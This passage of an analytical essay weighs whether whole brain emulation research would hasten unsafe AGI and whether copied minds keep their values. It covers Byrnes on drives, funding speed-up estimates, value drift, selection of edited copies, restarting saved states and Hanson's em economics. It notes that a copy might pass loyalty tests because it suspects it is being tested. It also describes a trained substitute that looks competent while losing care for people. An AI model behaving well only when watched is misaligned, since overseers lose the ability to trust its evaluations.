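Byrnes uses this difference to defend connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives and generate the signals that set the learning regions' goals. He wants researchers to understand the circuits for drives first and the learning algorithms much later. If the order were reversed, developers would have algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to make them compassionate.

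Byrnes argues that a wiring map helps much more with understanding the drives than with understanding how the cortex learns. A map of the cortex mostly records what the animal has already learned, much as a file of trained weights records what an AI has learned without containing the program that trained it. In the simple neuron model described earlier, a map helps to estimate each weight w_ij, but an AI developer wants the rule that changes w_ij. Scientists have also studied the cortex so heavily that Byrnes doubts a larger map would reveal much more about how it learns.

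The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits that each do a specific job. Researchers have studied few of them closely, except for those that control hunger, because they matter for obesity. In the 2026 comments, Byrnes estimated that there are a few thousand such neuron groups and that scientists carefully characterize about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could help researchers choose which groups to study, but it wouldn't explain what each one does.

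The essay's author partly accepts this, and believes "a little bit" that connectomics does more good than harm. But the author thinks that publishing a whole connectome would make partial emulations significantly easier, and that the human cortex might contain something useful that the mouse cortex lacks. Byrnes replied that small laboratories had long ago measured the features of cortical circuits that a large mapping project would measure.

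Byrnes is probably right about a single map, which contains little evidence of how the connections developed. His argument would weaken if mapping became cheap, because a laboratory could then map a hundred mice at different stages of learning the same task, compare the maps, and begin to infer the learning rule. Molecular labels, which he would like for studying the hypothalamus, would also give more information about learning in the cortex.

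The two also disagree about how to treat research that might speed up AI. Byrnes would accept a small chance of bringing AGI sooner in return for a good chance of learning how to make it safe. The author thinks that people in AI safety have often made this trade with bad results, and that funders have failed to tell the harmful projects from the harmless ones. The author compares this to a used-car lot that surely has a good deal somewhere, but where the buyer can't tell which car it is. Byrnes called this an overreaction, arguing that a poor record justifies closer scrutiny of an argument but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

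### Would the resulting AI lack human motives?

If Byrnes's theory is right, a developer could copy the brain's learning methods without its drives. The AI would then learn as well as a person, or better, while pursuing whatever goals the developer gave it. This may be the most likely outcome of current research, because most people who study the cortex with AI in mind pay little attention to where its reward signals come from.

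The theory could be mistaken. If human motives depend partly on the way the cortex learns, AI that copied its methods might acquire some of them. It could still be unsafe, because it might have human curiosity or ambition without human sympathy. A commenter on the essay was more hopeful, arguing that a chimpanzee emulation which somehow became superintelligent would probably be better aligned with people than a scaled-up language model. The author replied that the concern was other developers, not the chimpanzee itself. They could take parts of the emulation, train them for their own purposes, and get something powerful that cared about nobody. Emulation researchers who used machine learning to fill gaps in their models would already have begun that process.

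### Copying without understanding, or working in secret

An emulation project might try to avoid the problem by learning as little as possible. The essay describes a "copy only" project that would scan a brain in complete detail, down to the atoms if necessary, and run the result without working out how any of it functions. If the copy failed, the project would disband and publish nothing. The author grants that the idea is coherent but doesn't think it could work. The team would have to test small pieces, build models of single neurons and make simplifications, all of which produce partial emulations. Even a team that avoided all these steps would have a method for copying a piece of cortex by the time it could copy a whole brain.

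Byrnes thinks such a project would fail because it would need far more computing than is feasible. He points out that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time by simulating its individual transistors, although any phone can run a program that reproduces the game's logic. A brain is far more complicated than *Pong*, so engineers would have to understand which details they could leave out.

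A milder version would copy only the fast electrical signals and omit the update rules, as Shiu's fly model does, so it would not reveal the most dangerous knowledge. But the author expects a human emulation of this kind to be accurate for between one and 30 seconds, and wrong after ten minutes. Because it couldn't learn, it would be about as useful as a modern language model, which developers already have. One commenter hoped to combine many of these short-lived emulations into something more capable. The author questioned whether 30-second humans working together could do anything important within five years, and asked what they would add to existing AI.

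Alternatively, a single large, well-funded laboratory could do the dangerous research in secret, keeping its partial results to itself until the emulation worked. The author considers a leakproof project highly implausible. Employees leave and take methods with them, and the mere news that something is possible encourages others to try it. The project's physical scale would also attract attention. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes, while manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Manufacturing and tissue processing together would employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak.

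Most of those people wouldn't need to know how neurons learn, so a project that couldn't hide its existence might still keep its most sensitive findings within a small group. Byrnes allows that if human wiring maps were already available when scientists came to understand the brain, a project with very good secrecy and some luck might have emulations for a few years before anyone else had brain-like AI. That depends on rivals being unable to make the same discoveries, and they would be working from the same published neuroscience.

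### The weak record of neuroscience in AI

AI developers have so far taken little from neuroscience. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* classifies twenty major innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to the study of the brain. It finds a strong influence on only two, the original idea of neural networks in 1958 and the convolutional networks used in image recognition. Five more have a weak connection, and the other thirteen have none, including the transformer, which today's language models use. In some familiar examples of supposed influence, the AI method came first. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in prediction, nearly a decade before a 1997 finding about dopamine suggested that the brain does something similar.

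The appendix uses this record to estimate how much $100 million of emulation funding would speed up AGI. Let T be the number of years until AGI, f the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I the investment, and S the world's annual spending on neuroscience relevant to computation. Over T years, neuroscience saves about f × T years of work, and the investment accounts for I / (S × T) of the neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

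acceleration = f × I / S

The length of the timeline cancels out. In the central case, f is 3% and $100 million is 7% of a year's relevant spending, so the acceleration is 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
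| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

These figures are rough. The memo describes its appendices as less polished than the main text and mostly written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The appendix gives the result in days "per year of AI timeline", which would mean eight days if AGI were ten years away. This contradicts its statement that the timeline cancels out of the calculation. It also puts relevant neuroscience spending at $2–4 billion a year in one place and $1–2 billion in another, while the main text gives $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. Using the $0.5 billion figure would raise the central estimate to about two days, which is still tiny.

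The value of f matters more. The appendix estimates it at 3%, based partly on the list of innovations and partly on spending. The AI industry spends $100–200 billion a year on research, and would be making an enormous mistake if neuroscience were much more productive than its small budget suggests. The memo's author thinks zero is the single most likely value. The high case assumes a 20% chance per decade that a sudden insight from neuroscience advances AI by five years. With $1.4 billion of relevant spending a year, $100 million would then have about one chance in 700 of producing that insight, for an average speed-up of 2.6 days.

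The net-harm essay doesn't dispute the history but explains it differently. It argues that neuroscience has contributed little to AI because it hasn't yet learned much about how brains produce intelligence. If so, the past rate would be a poor guide to what happens once a project is close to success. The essay also considers ordinary neuroscience fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, whereas emulation research has a goal that requires them. The estimate assumes that a dollar spent on emulation contributes as much to AI as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience.

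If neuroscience came to supply half of all AI progress, and each dollar of emulation research contributed ten times as much as the average, the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about four months. The estimate of a day is therefore reasonable for a modest grant while the field is far from its goal, but it does not show that a nearly complete emulation would be harmless.

### Flourish and the demand for brain algorithms

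The essay cites the company Flourish as evidence that AI developers would use such results if they could. It says Flourish has $500 million and employs a neuroscientist who wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported on 30 April, citing unnamed sources, that the company was negotiating with investors at a $2.5 billion valuation and that Lux Capital and Google Ventures had agreed to take part. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported the $500 million total in June and attributed about a fifth of it to Bezos. The two articles agree on the valuation and the main investors, but the $500 million figure has only one original source, a *Wired* report on which SiliconANGLE relied.

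Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, the company plans an in-house laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex. Flourish says it aims to cut AI's energy use by more than a factor of ten, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to sell a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices. Flourish is therefore looking for roughly the knowledge that the essay's author most wants to keep out of AI research.

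Flourish shows that investors will pay for attempts to build better AI from brain research, though it has not shown that such research yields better AI. By the appendix's figures, the reported sum equals several months of the world's spending on relevant neuroscience. If an emulation laboratory published a good account of how cortical neurons learn, at least one well-funded company would now read it closely. But that company is already searching for the brain's learning methods and may find them without help from emulation research, which would then add less danger. The essay's author accepts that a race to complete an emulation might be worth trying if Flourish or another group had already found the dangerous algorithms, but thinks that until then a talented emulation team could still discover them first.

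How much such a discovery would matter depends partly on whether existing AI methods can reach AGI without it. Byrnes expected in 2023 that language models and their successors would stop improving before they could transform the world. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, the brain's learning algorithm could supply what existing methods lack. But if AI companies can reach AGI within a few years by improving those methods, emulation research will probably have contributed almost nothing by then.

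One of the essay's readers concluded that leaks from emulation research hardly matter, because if governments ban advanced AI research, nobody can exploit the leaks, and if they don't, AI companies will keep improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The author replied that a ban would be hardest to enforce against theoretical work, which needs few computers and is difficult to track. If governments stopped AI companies from training larger models but kept funding emulation, emulation laboratories could still discover algorithms that would make the ban harder to maintain.

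## Would an emulation keep the values of the person who was scanned?

Much of the worry about unfinished emulation research is that it could produce capable machines without human motives. People who favour emulation expect a finished emulation to have human motives because it starts as a copy of someone who has them. It might still lose them through value drift, which is a change in what a mind cares about that it or its creators would not have endorsed beforehand. An emulation's makers could cause drift by getting the update rules wrong or by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. Even a perfect copy could change because of the strange conditions in which it lived or because someone deliberately edited it.

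### Errors in the update rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* describes how a brain changes at several speeds. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and recent use makes a connection briefly stronger or weaker within seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and the brain grows and prunes connections over days to weeks. The slower the process, the more complicated its molecular machinery and the less biologists know about it. An emulation that reproduced the fast processes but not the slow ones could therefore answer every question correctly on its first day and be a different person a month later.

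Suppose the update rules store unpleasant events slightly too strongly. The emulated woman wakes with the right memories and sense of humour. A colleague criticizes her work, and she remembers it a little more sharply than she would have in her old brain. The next day she is wary of him, so their conversation goes badly, and she remembers that too sharply as well. After some weeks she has become suspicious, and she can give a reason for every suspicion. If such an error made a disposition 1% stronger each day and nothing corrected it, the disposition would be 2.7 times as strong after 100 days. Living brains have processes that pull runaway changes back towards normal, but an emulation would need the right update rules for those processes too.

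Models of learning are hard to get right because detailed scans destroy the tissue, so nobody can follow the relevant changes in an intact brain. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. Existing models reproduce how neurons respond to particular laboratory stimulation, and no one knows whether they also hold for a brain's natural, everyday activity.

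The memo compares the likely effects to those of drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences. The medical evidence for these comparisons is strongest for benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair memory formation. Anaesthetists often give one of them, midazolam, before unpleasant procedures, and a patient may talk and follow instructions throughout but remember very little afterwards. Someone could likewise have a short conversation with an emulation and not notice that it had the same memory problem.

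The comparison with SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, is the most relevant to values. According to the memo, these drugs alter emotional processing and behaviour. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that a single dose of one SSRI made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, at least when the harm was emotionally vivid. A modest chemical change thus shifted a moral judgement, though the effect was limited and temporary.

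The other two comparisons in the memo are weaker than its author suggests. The author writes that sleep deprivation "profoundly impairs consolidation", the process by which new memories become lasting. Newbury and colleagues pooled decades of experiments in 2021 and found that losing sleep before learning had a moderate effect on memory, and that losing it afterwards, when consolidation happens, had a smaller one. The genetic example is a variant that changes one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. The author says that the variant measurably affects cognitive style, but Barnett and colleagues combined the available studies in 2008 and found little or no link with performance on cognitive tests.

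Brains are sensitive to some molecular changes and tolerate others, and nobody has a list of which are which. Unlike the effects of a pill, an error in an emulation would not wear off. The memo contrasts this molecular sensitivity with the fast signalling between neurons, which seems robust, since patients who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. On this view, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably remain coherent but resemble someone after long-term drug use, with altered learning, emotion and personality. It might also enter states that no living brain can reach, for which medicine offers no comparison.

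One set of update rules might work for every emulation, since most differences between people seem to lie in their wiring. But genetic differences between people alter the proteins that carry out those rules. If these differences matter, an emulation with standard rules would keep the scanned person's memories but learn from new experience as an average person would. The weak result for COMT is mildly reassuring, though it concerns only one gene among thousands.

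### Gaps filled by machine learning

Researchers who can't measure a rule can train a substitute for it. They build as much of the model as they can from biological data, then have a computer adjust the unknown quantities until the whole model does something they can check. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of part of the fly's brain this way to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues fitted another model to the behaviour of real flies. The method will be more tempting for larger brains, because in mammals researchers will lack recordings of most of the cells.

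Usually many settings of the free quantities will pass the check, and nothing in the training favors the one that the brain uses. Training also restores competence more easily than motives, because a computer can score millions of attempts at a puzzle or a translation, but there is no comparable score for whether a mind still cares about its sister for the reasons it used to. The LessWrong essay against emulation research, discussed earlier, makes this point with an imagined copy that behaves just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges, because its learning methods are not human ones.

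The emulation is accurate for half a minute because, over so short a time, it relies almost entirely on connections that already existed at the scan. If a friend calls in tears, it will comfort her as the original person would have. What it learns from the call depends on the trained substitute. A human brain might store the friend's relief as something good in itself, while a substitute trained to finish tasks might strengthen whatever ended the call. After a thousand such calls, the emulation could be excellent at ending them but indifferent to the callers, and a test of its competence would show improvement throughout.

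How bad this would be depends on how much the researchers leave to training. Shiu's fly model had a single fitted number, which leaves almost no room for motives that the original brain lacked. There would be far more room if researchers trained a replacement for every slow process in the cortex. Training the replacement to imitate a person, rather than to succeed at tasks, should also help. But imitation needs examples that last as long as the behaviour being imitated, and nobody has a neuron-by-neuron record of someone changing their mind over a year.

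Engineers would have a reason to use the same method to cut costs even if the biology were complete. They could use distillation, training a smaller network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. The memo's author guesses that this could capture an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour at an affordable price, but is much less confident that it could capture how the emulation's beliefs develop over months. The full emulation might have to live through those months many times to produce enough training examples.

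### Life as a program

Even an exact copy might come to hold different values, because the person who was scanned had never lived in a computer. Better scans would not prevent a change caused by the new circumstances, since the original person would have changed in the same way.

Speed is the most obvious difference. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would experience more than eight years between monthly inspections. If a friend outside took an hour to answer a message, the emulation would wait four days. LessWrong users have discussed whether such isolation would damage an emulation's mental health. One suggested running a few emulations together at the same speed, since humans evolved in small bands. This would work if the project had several people to emulate and the hardware to run them. A project with only one emulation could pause it between messages or slow it down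 so that it could have human company, but either would sacrifice much of the advantage of speed. The problem would also be milder if early emulations could run at no more than about five times human speed, as the memo claims.

Copying is harder to compare with anything in ordinary life. Two copies of a man can't both return to his marriage, savings and plans. They may also come to disagree about what he would have wanted, each with an equal claim to know. A copy that expects to exist for only a few hours might care less about next year's consequences, or might care about nothing except continuing to exist.

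Preserving a person's values may also require a simulated body that supplies hunger, tiredness, a racing heart and the hormones that accompany affection or fear. Engineers might want to leave out fatigue and pain because workers perform better without them, but a person who never tires or hurts may gradually lose patience with people who do. This is speculation, because no such person exists to study. People who become paralysed keep much of their character, which suggests that character can survive some loss of bodily feeling, but they still have hormones, a heartbeat and human company.

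Finally, an early emulation might hold great power while being cut off from the rest of humanity. The LessWrong essay against emulation research describes this combination as a large risk. Human rulers provide some evidence about how power affects character, and little of it is encouraging. But even the most absolute rulers grew old and needed other people to carry out their orders, and an emulation might have neither limit.

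### Editing and selecting copies

Somebody might also change an emulation deliberately, most likely to make it more intelligent. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for software so tangled that changing one part affects the rest. They think emulations could enhance themselves in principle, but edited brains "can become inhuman fast". An emulation that edits itself has to judge the result with the mind it has just edited. If the change made it slightly more callous, it would be slightly less concerned about callousness when judging the next change.

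A project could make such changes without understanding the brain, by trying many and keeping whichever worked. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a project could put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the others. The project could do the same with software changes that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of the altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill and a few to be more productive.

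A LessWrong post on what would happen if emulation came before other forms of advanced AI argues that repeated selection of this sort could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is better at producing the next. It also argues that selecting for intelligence would be very likely to alter the copies' values. The reason is familiar from animal breeding. Suppose that a round of random edits produces 1,000 copies, whose scores on an intelligence test follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The project keeps the copy with the highest score. Let y be some other trait, such as compassion, σ the spread in y that the edits cause, and r the correlation between y and the test score. Then the expected change in y is

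Δy = r × i × σ

where i is how far the winner's score lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. For the best of 1,000 it is about 3.2. With a slight negative correlation, r = −0.2, compassion falls by about 0.65σ in one round and by about 6.5σ in ten, if each round's edits are equally large.

Such correlations are likely because the same parts of the brain do several jobs. Dopamine affects both concentration and what a person finds rewarding, so an edit that lets someone work for longer may do so by making them care less about other things. The correlation could also be positive, in which case compassion would rise. If it were zero, each winner would have a random value of y, and after ten rounds compassion would typically have moved by √10 × σ, or about 3.2σ, in one direction or the other. And since most random changes to a working brain do harm, any faculty that the project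 didn't test would tend to decay.

The project could also test for compassion and reject any copy that scored badly. But this would select for good test scores, which a clever copy that lacked compassion might also achieve.

The post suggests two ways to limit the damage. A project could wait a long time between rounds so the improved copies could work out how to make the next one safer, or it could stop once it had minds somewhat more intelligent than any human and ask them to find a better method. Both depend on the early copies still caring about the original values.

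According to the post's author, Hanson doubts that selection would get very far, because brains are fragile and nearly every random change will make them worse. The author replied that people can function after losing half the brain, and that electrical stimulation seems to improve performance on some narrow tasks. But surviving damage is not the same as benefiting from it, and a small gain on one task may come at the expense of something else.

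The readers also argued about how bad moderately altered values would be. The author thought the result could fall somewhere between the best possible future and extinction. If a mind kept all its goals and only weighed them differently, it might become powerful enough to satisfy nearly all of them. Dropping a goal entirely would be far worse in the author's view, because a more powerful mind would neglect that goal more thoroughly. A critic thought selection would more probably leave a mind that wanted people around and kept its sadism or desire for power, but had no compassion. The critic considered this worse than extinction. The critic added that nobody could satisfy both empathy and sadism, and the author answered that most pairs of goals don't conflict so directly. The author's hope depends on edits that change the strength of motives without removing any. If Byrnes is right that human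 drives depend on many small, specialized circuits, random edits could easily disable one of them.

### Is a person better known than a new AI?

The main reply to these worries is that every alternative is less well understood. Salamon and Shulman call emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. People have thousands of years of experience with human beings and can examine decades of a particular candidate's conduct, while a newly designed AI offers neither kind of evidence. A commenter on LessWrong added that emulation is close to all-or-nothing. A new AI can work well and have bad goals, but an emulation that works at all should have motives fairly close to the original's, so a rushed project has less opportunity to trade safety for speed. This argument is good for a project that copies everything but weak for one that fills gaps with machine learning, which can produce a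 working mind without the original's motives.

A project could also test an emulation by putting copies of one saved state through many staged situations, and no copy could learn from earlier trials to recognize them. Shulman thinks that exhaustive tests like these, together with direct observation of the software, could give a clear picture of a copy's loyalties. A project could also run the same saved state in company and in isolation to see how much of an emulation's drift comes from its circumstances. But a copy that knows such tests exist may behave well because it suspects it is in one, and a project can only stage the temptations it has thought of.

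The memo's author doubts that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have put much more work into designing, aligning and testing it. Making someone much more intelligent is also a bigger intervention than giving them a drug, and its effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to a system whose structure the developer chose. The author thinks it quite possible that copying alone would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". However, an emulation's makers could read every number in its file, just as AI developers can read a model's weights, and in both cases the difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean. This weakens the point about visibility, although developers do have practice with language models and no one has any with emulated people.

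A faithful copy might be untrustworthy because it would keep human flaws. When Salamon told her audience that emulations share our values, she added that this has its downsides and showed a picture of marching soldiers. People can be cruel to those they regard as enemies or inferiors, and many who have never been cruel have also never had the opportunity. A good record in ordinary life is much better evidence of how someone will behave in ordinary life than of how they would behave if they could think a hundred times faster than their critics and copy themselves at will.

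The first people to be emulated would also be unusual. The LessWrong post on selection points out that volunteers for a destructive scan will tend to tolerate risk. Those who then agreed to experiments on their own copies would have to be people who were not horrified by a long series of broken copies. Both tendencies work against caution. A commenter proposed using brains already frozen after death, which would remove the need for a volunteer willing to die, although people who pay for freezing are not typical either. The author hoped for some selection toward caution, since enthusiasts for emulation are often worried about AI safety, but expected this effect to be smaller.

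The case for trusting an emulation of a carefully chosen person over an unfamiliar AI seems strong if the copy is accurate and its life is fairly normal. The case weakens as the emulation's situation departs from those conditions, and most proposed uses involve running emulations fast, copying them or enhancing them.

### Restarting from a saved state

The simplest remedy for drift is to undo it. A project could save the emulation in a condition that everyone has checked, let a copy work for a day, delete it, and start again the next morning from the same file. Shulman observes that the members of a superorganism, his term for a group of related emulations who accept deletion for the group's aims, could agree to this so that their values never had time to diverge. Restarting would also limit the harm from wrong update rules. If an emulation stays accurate for a day, nobody has to run it for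 two. (A government could use the same procedure to keep its forces loyal.)

The drawback of restarting an emulation from the same save every day is that it loses what it learned each day. Each copy could leave notes for the next, but notes don't transmit skill, and a copy that runs for only a day couldn't learn a task that takes three weeks to learn. The save also becomes more out of date. Ten years after it was made, each copy would have to start its day by hearing ten years of news, including what had happened to its family.

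Shulman proposes letting a copy study for as long as it needs, then saving a new state from which to make the workers. The new state would keep what the copy learned, along with anything else that changed while it studied. The project would have to test the new state as thoroughly as the old one and compare it with the original as well as its immediate predecessor, since many small, acceptable changes can add up to one that nobody would have accepted. Large organizations would need many such states. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports that Shulman sees no reason why using the same file in different parts of a large system should cost more than using different ones. That is right about storage, but a surgeon and a tax lawyer need different training, so they would soon have different files, and each would need its own tests.

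Restarting also ends somebody's life, or at least part of it, because the copy that disappears in the evening has memories that no one else has. Shulman thinks that many people could accept this. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whatever body or machine carries it. On a view like that, losing a day's copy might be no worse than forgetting a drunken night. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that he dies.

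Unlike the evening copy, however, the traveller in the survey arrives with every memory intact. The copy's consent is also doubtful, because the person who agreed to the arrangement is the one in the saved file. A copy that has run for an hour has changed very little and will probably still agree. One that has run for a year may have new friends or convictions it wants to keep. As a copy's values change, the case for restarting it gets stronger, but the copy becomes less likely to accept.

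A project could store its later selves instead of deleting them, in the hope of running them again some day. The memo estimates that the structural data for one human brain would fill about two petabytes, which would cost about $40,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Saving only the differences between copies would greatly reduce this cost, but the archive would still grow, and the people in it would have gone to sleep expecting to wake up.

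### Telling drift from growth

All of these remedies assume that someone can tell harmful drift from moral growth. People's values change throughout their lives, and we often think better of them for it. Restarting an emulation of an eighteenth-century slave owner every morning would keep his values stable, including his acceptance of slavery.

One LessWrong commenter argues that people confuse two kinds of change. In the first, someone wants different things because they have learned more about the world or thought harder about what they already cared about, which the commenter considers good. In the second, what they want for its own sake changes for accidental reasons, which the commenter considers almost always bad. By this test, a woman who gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals has undergone the first kind of change. If she stopped caring about animals because of a fault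 in her update rules, that would be the second. Many cases are less clear. A woman who had never cared about animals but began to after spending a year with them might have discovered what her sympathy implied or acquired a new value, and she may not be able to tell which.

Asking whether she would have endorsed the change beforehand helps only partly. The slave owner would have rejected his later opinions if someone had read them out to him, but he might still have agreed that he ought to change his mind if he heard good arguments and got to know the people he owned. It therefore seems better to ask whether a person would have approved of the process that changed them than whether they would have liked the result. A faulty learning rule fails that test whatever values result, while a year of conversation would usually pass unless someone had arranged the conversations to manipulate the person.

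Fixing an emulation's values permanently would also not guarantee that it acted on them well. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a civilization that permanently commits itself to maximizing pleasure, then accepts a clever but mistaken argument about how to produce more of it. The civilization ends up producing something other than pleasure, though its official goal never changes. Byrnes, writing about AI, points out that every human generation hands the world to successors whose decisions it can't predict, and that we don't call this a failure. The comparison is partly fair, but human generations replace each other over decades, their brains work by the same rules, and they contain many people who disagree, so one person's aberration seldom decides much. A few fast emulations with a common ancestor would have none of these safeguards.

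If an emulation's values changed, no one would be an obvious judge of whether the change was damage or a reasonable response to experience. The original person is dead. The emulation knows its own reasons best, but its judgement may be faulty. Relatives remember what the person was like, but may mistake any change for damage. A project could run an earlier saved copy, which would still have the original values, and have it question the later one. But the earlier copy would lack the experiences that led to the change, and if it listened for long enough to understand them, it might change too. The people who run the computer would be the worst placed to decide, because they would benefit from an obedient emulation. If an emulation began to object to its work, the company running it could call this value drift, restart the emulation from a copy saved on the day it signed its contract, and sincerely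 believe that this had fixed a fault.

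## What would competition among copied minds select for?

A population's values can change even if no individual's values do. Suppose engineers emulate a hundred people perfectly and none of their values drift. If one woman makes a million copies of herself and the other 99 make none, almost every emulation will share her opinions, including those about how much leisure a good life needs. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that wages would largely determine who multiplies in this way, and that those copied most would be capable people willing to work for very little.

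### Copying until wages meet costs

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether copies of her exist. Someone offers to pay for one. The copy won't get her husband or her paintings, but it will know all the law she knows and can start work at once. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. A lender could pay for the copy's hardware and recover the money from its wages. She and her copies would keep accepting such offers until pay fell to the lowest income at which she thinks life is worth living.

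Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 lawyers earn $10 an hour, that an emulation does the job equally well, and that its hardware rents for $1 an hour. How far copying goes depends on how much more legal work customers buy as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε. If N₀ workers earn a wage of w₀, then N workers earn

w = w₀ × (N / N₀)^(−1/ε)

If ε = 1, customers spend the same total at any price, so each doubling of the workforce halves the wage. If ε = 2, they buy much more as the price falls, so each doubling lowers the wage by only 29%.

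| Lawyers | Hourly wage if ε = 1 | Hourly wage if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 200,000 | $5.00 | $7.07 |
| 400,000 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 800,000 | $1.25 | $3.54 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.00 (copying stops) | $3.16 |
| 3,200,000 | | $1.77 |
| 6,400,000 | | $1.25 |
| 10,000,000 | | $1.00 (copying stops) |

Strong demand therefore leads to many more copies, but the final wage is the same. If factories could double the number of emulations every month, the wage would reach $1 after a little over three months in the first case and just under seven months in the second.

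Ordinary people can't reproduce fast enough to do this to themselves. According to Bostrom (2009), the world economy grew by about 3% a year in the early 2000s and the population by just over 1%, so the average person got richer. Emulations need no childhood or schooling, and Hanson expects their number to grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and somebody can pay for it.

Hardware might be scarce for a while. Shulman points out that copying would then raise the rent on hardware and lower wages until the two were equal. If there were only enough computers for the workforce to reach 500,000, the wage with ε = 1 would be $2, the rent would also rise to $2, and the computers' owners would keep the extra dollar.

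The process doesn't require most emulations to want copies. If 99 emulated lawyers refuse to copy themselves for less than $5 an hour and one will do it for $1.10, the wage still falls to $1.10. There are then more lawyers than ever, nearly all of them copies of one person, and the other 99 are out of work. A trade in which nobody had been scanned would not be safe for long either, because an emulation could borrow money to learn the trade and then copy itself, spreading the cost of training over every copy. Hanson thought that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies.

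In his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson roughly estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. In the example above, that would be at most about $4 an hour.

### Workers and owners

A human lawyer competing with these copies would have to accept the same pay for the same work. That pay would cover a copy's computer and electricity, but not her food and housing. If computers got cheaper, the wage would fall further.

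But the economy would be far richer. With ε = 2, customers would spend ten times as much on legal work and get a hundred times as much of it. Hanson expects much of the gain to go to people who own land, company shares, factories or the loans that pay for new emulations. Someone who had lived on wages and saved nothing would have no share in that part of the gain. *The Age of Em* suggests that the world economy might double every few weeks. If it doubled every month, $1,000 in shares that kept pace with it would be worth about $4.1 million after a year.

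In 1994 Hanson advised people to prepare by spreading their savings widely and, if financial firms would allow it, trading part of their future wages for shares in a fund. He recognized that many people would do neither and would then ask politicians for help. He thought governments should tax emulations and their copies to share the gains, since a ban would prevent those gains. He added in a footnote that, counted per head, such a tax would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich. Millions of emulated lawyers earning a dollar an hour would be supporting retired humans in comfort, and the system would require the emulations' consent or obedience.

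Hanson nevertheless pictures humans living comfortably on the margins of the new economy. Their comfort would depend entirely on emulations continuing to respect their property. He argued in 1994 that groups who could seize power seldom do. Short people, in his example, could kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and would worry about which group would be next. He concluded that humans should let emulations live, work and trade among them, because segregated classes do rebel. Integration seems sensible, but the comparison is too reassuring, because emulations could outnumber humans a thousand to one, think faster than they do, and work for bare subsistence while paying them dividends.

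### Who would be left?

Falling wages would also select for emulations who found life on a dollar an hour worth living, because the others would stop making copies. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with what Hanson calls "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay.

He expects selection over many rounds to favour whatever values give a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, rather than a fanatical desire to copy. An emulation that copied itself for the pleasure of company would become common for a while, then run out of money. A lineage could keep any pleasure that made its members more productive, but would lose ground by spending on any other. Raising a child would rarely be profitable, since an adult copy is cheaper. Dread of deletion would also reduce returns. An emulation without it would send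 a copy to attempt a venture that was likely to fail but would make a fortune if it succeeded.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much the pleasures slow a lineage's growth. Suppose two equally large lineages reinvest their earnings, but one spends a little more on leisure and so grows by 9% a month instead of 10%. The slower lineage would still make up a quarter of their combined population after ten years, but less than half a percent after fifty. Its members needn't be poor even then, and might own more than they started with. Hanson describes reluctant copiers as leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". But their shrinking share of the population matters if we care about what most minds will be like.

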